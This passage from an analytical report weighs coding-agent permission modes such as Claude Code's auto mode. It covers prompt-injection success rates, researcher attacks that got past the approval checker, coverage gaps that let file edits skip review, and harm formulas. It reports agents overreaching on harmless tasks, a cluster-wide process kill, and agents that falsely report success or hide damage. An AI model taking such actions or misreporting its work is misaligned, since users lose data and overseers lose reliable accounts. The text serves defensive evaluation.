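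Attacks that adapt to the model also succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks. Fable 5 resisted all 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs, but Digital Applied (2026) reported from the model's system card that 0.41% of adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded against it, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. This result is about the model and does not show how much protection auto mode adds.

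Figures for OpenAI's model vary in the same way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that malicious instructions hidden in content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in an average of 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's own tests. Trajectory Labs measured 19.03% for the same model in full-access mode. A user's chance of suffering an attack also depends on how often the agent reads hostile content, so neither figure measures that chance.

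There are other reasons to be cautious about the Trajectory Labs result. Anthropic paid for the test and published it in an article that promoted auto mode. The testers had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the results. The comparison was fair because the attacks were unfamiliar to every tested model, but a determined attacker would practice on the model they meant to attack. The comparison with Codex also became outdated quickly, since OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

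Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but he asked for more independent confirmation. He had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents for 2026, and said he would like to be proved wrong. He also described an attack that he did not think any version of auto mode could stop. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported three small tests of attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode, with five runs each. The attacks succeeded in three or four runs of each test.

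Those samples are far too small to give a general success rate, and Rehberger presented them that way. They also don't contradict the result of zero in the 72 scenarios, which did not include his attacks. But they show that the second limit in the table is not reliable against a skilled attacker. The rule of three assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and attackers have good reason to use different ones.

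### Whether auto mode is a security boundary

Anthropic does not present auto mode as a security boundary. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company closed Rehberger's report as informative, meaning that it did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. Its position was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort checker, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing network traffic.

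Consistent with this, Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. The August article also states that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

Rehberger still saw a mixed message in Anthropic advertising a 0% attack success rate while treating a working attack as outside what the feature promises. Crosley considers the company's position honest but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since the 0% is a test result rather than a guarantee. But auto mode is now the default, and a user who has seen only the 0% figure could reasonably conclude that isolation is no longer necessary.

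An approver can even block an agent's response to an attack that has already succeeded. In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked it. A checker that lacks the agent's reason for stopping a program may classify the action as destructive, so users can't rely on a compromised agent to clean up after an attack.

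Crosley recommends keeping auto mode on because it blocks many destructive actions and spares users frequent prompts. Crosley also recommends adding limits that do not depend on auto mode, such as running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting which addresses they can contact, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. Willison reached a similar conclusion and wants to find practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

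These limits are hard to apply when the agent needs outside information to do its work. Crosley quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that sandboxes are "only a very small part of the solution" in such cases, because something still has to judge what passes through the sandbox's opening. In Claude Code, for example, sandboxed commands have no network access by default, but the agent can name the addresses a command needs. In auto mode, the permission checker decides whether to open those addresses for that command, so part of the sandbox's boundary depends on the checker it is supposed to back up.

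In the invoice example, even a strict list of addresses would not help, because the auditor's address has to be on it. The agent needs the raw invoices to calculate the totals and email access to send them. It would be safer for the agent to prepare the report in a session that cannot send anything, and for the user to open the file and email it. This takes the user a minute or two and lets them see the invoice rows in the file before deciding whether to send it.

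## Measuring whether a mode lowered harm

An approver's catch rate is the share of dangerous actions it stops, or one minus its miss rate. Total harm can still be high when the catch rate is high, because it also depends on how many dangerous actions the agent proposes, how many of them reach the approver, and how much damage is done by the actions that aren't stopped.

### From catch rates to expected harm

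A simple formula combines these quantities:

expected harm = actions × share dangerous × (1 − coverage × catch rate) × average severity

The first two terms give the number of dangerous actions over a period such as a month. The term in brackets is the share of those actions that get through, because they never reached the approver or because the approver allowed them. Severity is the damage done by an action that gets through, in any unit that suits the team, such as hours of repair work.

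The catch rate should count only the refusals that hold. The formula treats its terms as separate, but changing the mode can alter all of them.

The share of dangerous actions depends on both the agent and the model that runs it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 500 harmless requests with approval checks turned off, for about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Depending on the model, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Among agents running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%.

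Differences between agents can matter more than differences between the checkers that approve their actions. When Yang and colleagues gave three products the same 128 tasks, 13 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes in Claude Code, 24 in Qwen Code and 54 in Codex. Codex's checker approved six times as many out-of-scope actions as Claude Code's, because Codex's agent proposed 3.5 times as many and its checker missed 1.7 times as large a share of them.

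Average severity must be measured over the dangerous actions that get through, not over all dangerous actions. Suppose nine dangerous actions would each take an hour to repair and a tenth action would take 100 hours. An approver that stopped only the nine small ones would catch 90% of the dangerous actions and leave 100 hours of repairs, while one that stopped only the tenth would catch 10% and leave nine hours. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code's checker missed a smaller share of out-of-scope actions in high-impact environments, which would lower the average severity of what it lets through.

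### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and equally severe. The table applies catch rates from Anthropic's tester study and the stress test to these actions. The last column shows by what factor the number of actions could increase under the checker before as many dangerous ones got through as under human review of the original 10,000.

| Approver | Coverage | Catch rate | Dangerous actions that get through | Break-even increase in actions |
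|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 10 | – |
| People, tester study | 100% | 13.6% | 8.6 | – |
| Checker, tester study | 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 7.9 times |
| Checker, tester study, with the stress test's coverage | 63.2% | 89% | 4.4 | 2.0 times |
| Checker, stress test | 63.2% | 29.7% | 8.1 | 1.1 times |

The last column comes from setting the two amounts of harm equal. If severity and the share of dangerous actions stay the same, then:

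break-even increase = (1 − 0.136) ÷ (1 − coverage × catch rate)

For the checker with 63.2% coverage and an 89% catch rate, this is 0.864 ÷ 0.438, or about 2.0.

These rates come from different test sets, so the table shows how sensitive the result is to each number and is not a forecast. Nobody has measured how many of the stress test's actions people would have caught.

The 63.2% coverage figure is also slightly off for this purpose, because it is the share of all state-changing actions that reached the checker. Among out-of-scope actions alone, the share was 64.1% (91 of 142). Using that figure would change 4.4 to 4.3 and leave 8.1 unchanged.

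The row for people assumes that every dangerous action produces a prompt. If a user's allow rules let 36.8% of those actions run without one, 9.1 would get through instead of 8.6. But some people review far more carefully than the testers did. If every dangerous action did produce a prompt, a reviewer who caught more than 56% of them would do better than the checker in the fourth row, and one who caught more than 19% would do better than the checker in the last row.

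### Harm in real sessions

The main field evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 article. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

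Serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. The article does not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the flagged cases of serious harm would be 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. The result would reverse at any flagging rate more than about 2.6 times as high in auto mode. The rate could be that high if the systems also flagged sessions because of actions the checker had blocked, which would add sessions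 to the auto mode group without adding harm. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often than auto mode sessions, the true gap would be wider than the published one.

Users also chose their mode. Claude Code still started in manual mode at the time, so the auto mode sessions came from people who had switched to it, perhaps only for some of their work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions offer more chances to cause serious damage, and their rate of such damage could be higher even if both modes stopped the same share of dangerous actions.

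Session length may bias the comparison the other way. Auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, since the agent stops less often. If so, the same rate of harm per session would mean less harm per action.

The grading may also bias the comparison in the checker's favor. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the checker had wrongly concluded that the user consented. A grading model that made the same mistake would count those misses as requested harm and leave them out of the 2.4%. The mistake would remove fewer cases from the manual group, because no checker had already blocked the actions that clearly lacked consent. Anthropic reports no human check of the grades.

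The comparison is still useful because it concerns real work and its result is in the same direction as the tester study's. It is some evidence that auto mode was not much more dangerous than manual approval for the people who chose it. But it does not show that switching to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

The number of blocked actions doesn't show how much harm a mode prevented, because some of those actions may have been legitimate. A team at Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the checker is useful. But at the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 legitimate actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block, if the errors were independent. The denials at Gusto could therefore have stopped many dangerous actions or none.

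### What 290 reports of damage add

Public reports provide details missing from Anthropic's percentages, such as how the harm happened and whether the user could repair it. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated impact.

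User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without prompts, so review did not cover them. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, and review failed to catch the danger. Six reports involved both problems. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218, with overlaps, so poor review was often only one of several causes.

The reports are most useful for estimating severity. In the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered from the damage, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Permanent losses are probably a smaller share of the damage in ordinary use, because people have little reason to report damage they fixed in a minute.

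In 42% of cases, the harm affected system files, personal files or secrets outside the project folder. Version control would not normally protect these.

The reports also show why a team can't rely on the agent to report damage. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the time it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% of the time it gave a false account. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but that finding is biased too, because damage that nobody notices rarely gets reported.

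### More work and longer runs

The break-even figures matter only if people give their agents more to do under auto mode, and there are signs that they do. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, often runs three or four sessions in parallel. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar change in OpenAI's Codex, which stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

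None of these figures measures the increase in the number of actions, which is the input to the formula. An agent that no longer stops for prompts will run longer between interruptions even if it takes the same actions. But if a ninefold increase in uninterrupted time did mean nine times as many actions, that increase would exceed even 7.9, the most favorable break-even point in the worked example.

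Anthropic reports a 25% increase in pull requests among customers who adopted auto mode, which is a better guide because it measures finished work. If actions rose by the same proportion, the checker would let through 1.4 dangerous actions with full coverage, 5.5 with the coverage gap and 10.2 at the stress-test catch rate, compared with 8.6 under human review at the original volume. Even in the third case, where the total would rise, harm per pull request would be about 6% lower because the team would also have finished more work.

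Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the 25%. Developers who already produced more may have been quicker to adopt auto mode, in which case the mode caused only part of the difference.

Changes over time are also hard to attribute to a mode, because users and their tasks can change during the same period. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that the longest Claude Code turns had become somewhat shorter since mid-January. The company said the likely explanations were that the number of users had doubled and that people had moved from holiday hobby projects to more limited work tasks.

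Longer unattended runs can also make harm more severe. Someone watching the agent can stop it after the first wrong deletion, but an unattended agent that makes a mistake at 11 p.m. may build on it until morning. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran, but if it had missed them, they would have done far more damage than a mistake in one project folder.

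The extra exposure is less of a concern for people who would otherwise use bypass mode. Their agents can already run unattended, so auto mode won't necessarily lead them to delegate more. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks.

### What a randomized trial would need

Nobody appears to have published a randomized field comparison of permission modes. The closest study with human users is Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, but it used a simulated assistant and did not randomize every participant. Ji and colleagues ran the same requests in bypass mode and auto mode, but no person reviewed the actions.

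When a vendor changes the default mode, it could first give the new default to a randomly chosen half of accounts. Comparing everyone in the two halves, including people who later switched modes, would remove the bias that arises when users choose their own modes. The vendor would need to check a random sample of all sessions for harm, and the graders should not know which default each account received.

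Such a trial would have to be large because serious harm is rare. If one manual session in 1,000 contained serious harm and auto mode halved that rate, the trial would need about 47,000 sessions in each mode for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. It would need more if each user contributed many sessions, or if many users switched out of their assigned mode.

### How a team can test its own setup

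Most teams cannot run a trial that large, but they can measure coverage and catch rates by creating the dangerous situations themselves.

**1. The team lists irreversible actions,** meaning those it could not undo or could undo only with great effort. These might include deleting data on a shared server, canceling a colleague's job, changing production settings, sending messages and exposing passwords. In their survey of developers, Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions may run freely, which need approval and who checks the effects. They also advise reviewing an agent's actions separately from its code.

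**2. Checking which actions reach an approver.** The team asks the agent to perform each listed action in a disposable copy of the project with dummy passwords, then looks in the log for a prompt or a decision by the checker. The test should use the team's real settings, including saved allow rules, and repeat each request because an agent may do the same job in different ways. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the agent deleted branches only through Git commands, which the checker reviewed. But 42 of its 89 actions in the job-cancellation tasks were file edits, which the checker did not review. If a listed action can run without review, the team can add a deny rule, tighten the sandbox or remove the agent's access.

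**3. Harmless tests** The harness can test people by occasionally showing a fake dangerous prompt, as in Anthropic's tester study. People should know that tests will happen but not when, and the tests should be rare enough that nobody expects one in every session.

The team can test agents and checkers by planting a trap, such as a file that looks like clutter but stands for something valuable. Qu and colleagues accepted a scenario only if the agent could finish the task without triggering any trap, and if a scripted cautious run triggered fewer traps than a careless one.

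The tests should include plausible overreach as well as obvious dangers, with requests worded as vaguely as real ones. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what the user had authorized from a set of tasks, Claude Code's overreach rate rose from zero to 17.1%. A team whose tests spell out limits that real requests leave unstated would underestimate overreach.

**4. Misses and false blocks.** For each planted action, the team records whether it reached the approver, what the approver decided and whether a refusal stopped the action. To measure false blocks, the team also needs a sample of legitimate actions, and the person who requested the work should judge whether each blocked action was legitimate. Wu and colleagues say that productivity studies should count supervision effort, so the team should also record review time.

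Twenty planted actions per mode are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 89%, but not 80% from 90%. An observed rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 20 planted actions and about 8 points with 100.

Routine monitoring can't replace these tests. OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects a request, how much delay the reviewer adds and how often users override it. These numbers show how much the reviewer interferes with work, and overrides can point to false blocks, but none of them identify dangerous actions that the reviewer approved.

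The agent's account of its work is also unreliable. In Dhuri's tests with a rules file, Codex reported in 11 of 36 steps that it had completed the task even though fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

**5. The team should compare modes on the same tasks.** Each run should start from a fresh, disposable copy of the project and use the same model and software version. The team should repeat the runs, since agents and checkers can behave differently each time. It should also run the tasks with no approval step. Without those runs, a mode could appear to prevent harm when the agent had never attempted anything dangerous.

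The team can compare approvers more directly by having them judge the same commands. Wu and colleagues put most of the approvers they compared into the same harness when they tested Caper. To test manual mode, the team needs people to answer the prompts, including late in a long session. After each run, the team compares the final files and services with the intended result and counts unwanted changes and unfinished work.

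The team can use these results in the formula to decide what to improve. In the worked example, with 63.2% coverage and an 89% catch rate, 4.4 dangerous actions get through. Sending every action to the checker would reduce that to 1.1, while a perfect checker with the same coverage would reduce it only to 3.7. At the stress-test catch rate, improving the checker would help more. Full coverage would reduce the number only from 8.1 to 7.0, while a perfect checker would reduce it to 3.7. Because vendors often change their models and block rules, the team should repeat the tests after each major update.
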